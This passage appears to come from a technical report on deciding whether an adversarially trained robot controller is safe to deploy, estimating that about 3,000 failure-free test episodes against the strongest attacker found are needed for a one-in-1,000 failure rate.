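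Finally, the decision requires evidence about the controller's lowest returns under the stated threat, gathered from fresh episodes against the strongest attacker found, as in the earlier protocol. For a tolerated rate of one failure in 1,000 attacked episodes, that means about 3,000 episodes without a failure. Most of these would have to be simulated, with enough hardware tests to check that the simulator predicts when the real robot falls. The result would still cover only the attackers tested, so a stronger attack or a newly exposed sensor would require a new decision.
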